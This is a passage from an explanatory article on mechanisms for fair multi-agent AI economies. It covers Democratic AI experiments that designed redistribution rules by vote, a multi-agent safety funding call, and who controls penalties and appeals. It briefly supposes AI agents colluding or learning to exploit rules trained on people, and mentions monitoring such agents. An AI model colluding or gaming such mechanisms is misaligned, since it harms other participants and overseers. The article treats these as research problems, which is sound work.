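A separate currency could also make the market fairer. Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everybody starts with the same budget and bids for shared resources such as computing power. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover money to their own. However, a more skilled agent would still spend the same budget more effectively, and people without an agent would need some other way to take part.

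These proposals have not been tested experimentally, and they face a social dilemma of their own. No single actor sets an economy's permeability, and each company may gain by connecting its agents directly to its customers and bank accounts, even if all of them would be safer with barriers. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilot projects, such as running a university campus's energy grid or sharing out water in a farming district.

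### Rules designed by AI and tried on people

An AI system can also search for a good rule, which people can then try. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a public goods game with four people. One person received 10 coins each round and the others received between 2 and 10 each. Everyone could put coins into a pot, which grew by 60% and was then shared out according to a rule.

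The table compares three standard rules. In the example, the richer player has 10 coins and gives 5, while the others have 2 coins each and give both. The last column shows how many people preferred the AI's rule to each of the standard ones, across all levels of inequality tested.

| Standard rule | Richer player gets back | Each other player gets back | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
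| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

To design a rule with AI, the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. Another network then used trial and error to find a rule that these virtual players would vote for. The researchers tested the rule on new people, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. In the final tests, participants played ten rounds under each of two rules before voting. The chance that a rule was used in the last rounds equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

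The AI's rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It also won 63.3% of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. Assuming that people are perfectly rational can lead a designer to a worse rule. When the researchers designed a rule using virtual players that maximised their own earnings, it neglected the richer player, who soon stopped contributing, and real people preferred the original by 57.2% to 42.8%.

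The AI's rule had no clear advantage over the third rule in the table when inequality was greatest. It got 47.4% of the votes, and the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

The 2025 study made the problem harder by letting the shared resource run out. Four people shared a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, a rule divided some or all of the pool among them, and each person chose how much to return. Returned units grew by 40%, so if the rule handed out the whole pool, people had to return about 71% of it to keep it from shrinking. This time the AI's objective was to maximise the total people kept over the whole game. Koster and colleagues compared its rule with equal shares, shares in proportion to each person's last return, and an even mixture of the two. Forty groups played under each rule.

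| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four people still taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI's rule | 65% | about 36% |

Equal shares encouraged free-riding. Under the proportional rule, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on, so people dropped out, sometimes until only one was left. The AI typically excluded a free rider for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. Under the AI's rule, people earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal.

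The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated this behaviour. If the pool holds $R$ units and person $i$ returned $c_i$ in the previous round, that person receives

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

With a full pool, $w$ is 1 and everybody gets the same share. With 180 units, $w$ is about 0.1, so the shares depend almost entirely on what people returned. In a second experiment, this simple rule produced about as much as the AI's and shared it more equally. People later earned more in total under a retrained version of the AI's rule, but less equally, and they still preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked but had told people only the goal of the AI's.

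In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from game to game under the AI's rule and fell under the proportional one, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the benefit. The participants in both studies came from the UK and the USA, and all the players were people; AI only set the shares. A rule trained on human behaviour might work badly if half the players were AI agents, which could learn to exploit it. Large societies also have many overlapping pools, a case that *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines.

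### Money for research on large populations

Much of the evidence for these instruments comes from small groups. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (11 June 2026) announced a joint call for research with the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences, with up to $10 million in funding and support from Google.org. The partners expect millions of agents from different organisations to interact soon, and point out that most safety tests still examine models in isolation.

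The call covers realistic and repeatable test environments, such as virtual marketplaces. It also covers research on how group abilities emerge as populations grow, how networks of agents fail, and how to detect dangerous properties that no single agent has. The other topics are attempts to break systems for identity, reputation and commitment, and methods for monitoring agents already in use and limiting the harm they do together.

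Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in autumn 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, grants can be as large as $1 million, so the money would cover about ten of that size. Applicants must show why companies wouldn't solve the problem for commercial reasons. The call excludes research that mainly advocates a particular policy or law, so it is better suited to finding out which rules work than to deciding who should make them.

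### Who writes the rules

Each of these instruments gives somebody power. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility of a legal ban on dealings with unregistered agents, which would let whoever issued the registrations shut a person's agent out of the market. The designer of an auction decides what counts as a valid bid. In *Institutional AI*, the researchers chose which patterns would count as collusion and the penalty for each offence.

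Publishing the rules helps, because a firm can see which rule led to a fine and check the record. But under the governance graph, a penalised firm can only change its behaviour or, if it has been warned or suspended, wait for the penalty to run out. A firm that specialises because it makes one product more cheaply cannot argue that the program has misjudged it. Customers, whom the rules are supposed to protect, have no say. The graph could include a step for appealing to a person.

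A market can crash in minutes, and appeals take longer, so it seems reasonable to let software impose short, reversible freezes but require a human decision before any lasting penalty. Even a short freeze can cost a seller a day's business, so the operator should have to pay for mistaken freezes to give it a reason to avoid them.

Voting gives people more influence, but the players in the 2022 experiment could choose only between two rules that others had selected. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule designed to win majorities may sacrifice a minority, and suggest adding protections like those in law. They also reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide whether to put a policy into practice. The 2025 experiment shows why that decision shouldn't depend on performance alone. The researchers had told the AI to maximise total earnings, but people preferred a rule they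 could understand, even though it earned them slightly less.

A simple rule may be worth some loss of efficiency because people can more easily explain what is wrong with it and challenge it. They also need an authority that can change the rule, or another market to move to. If nearly all trade passed through one agent market, sellers who left would lose most of their customers. Competition would then no longer protect them, and a vote or a court would have to.
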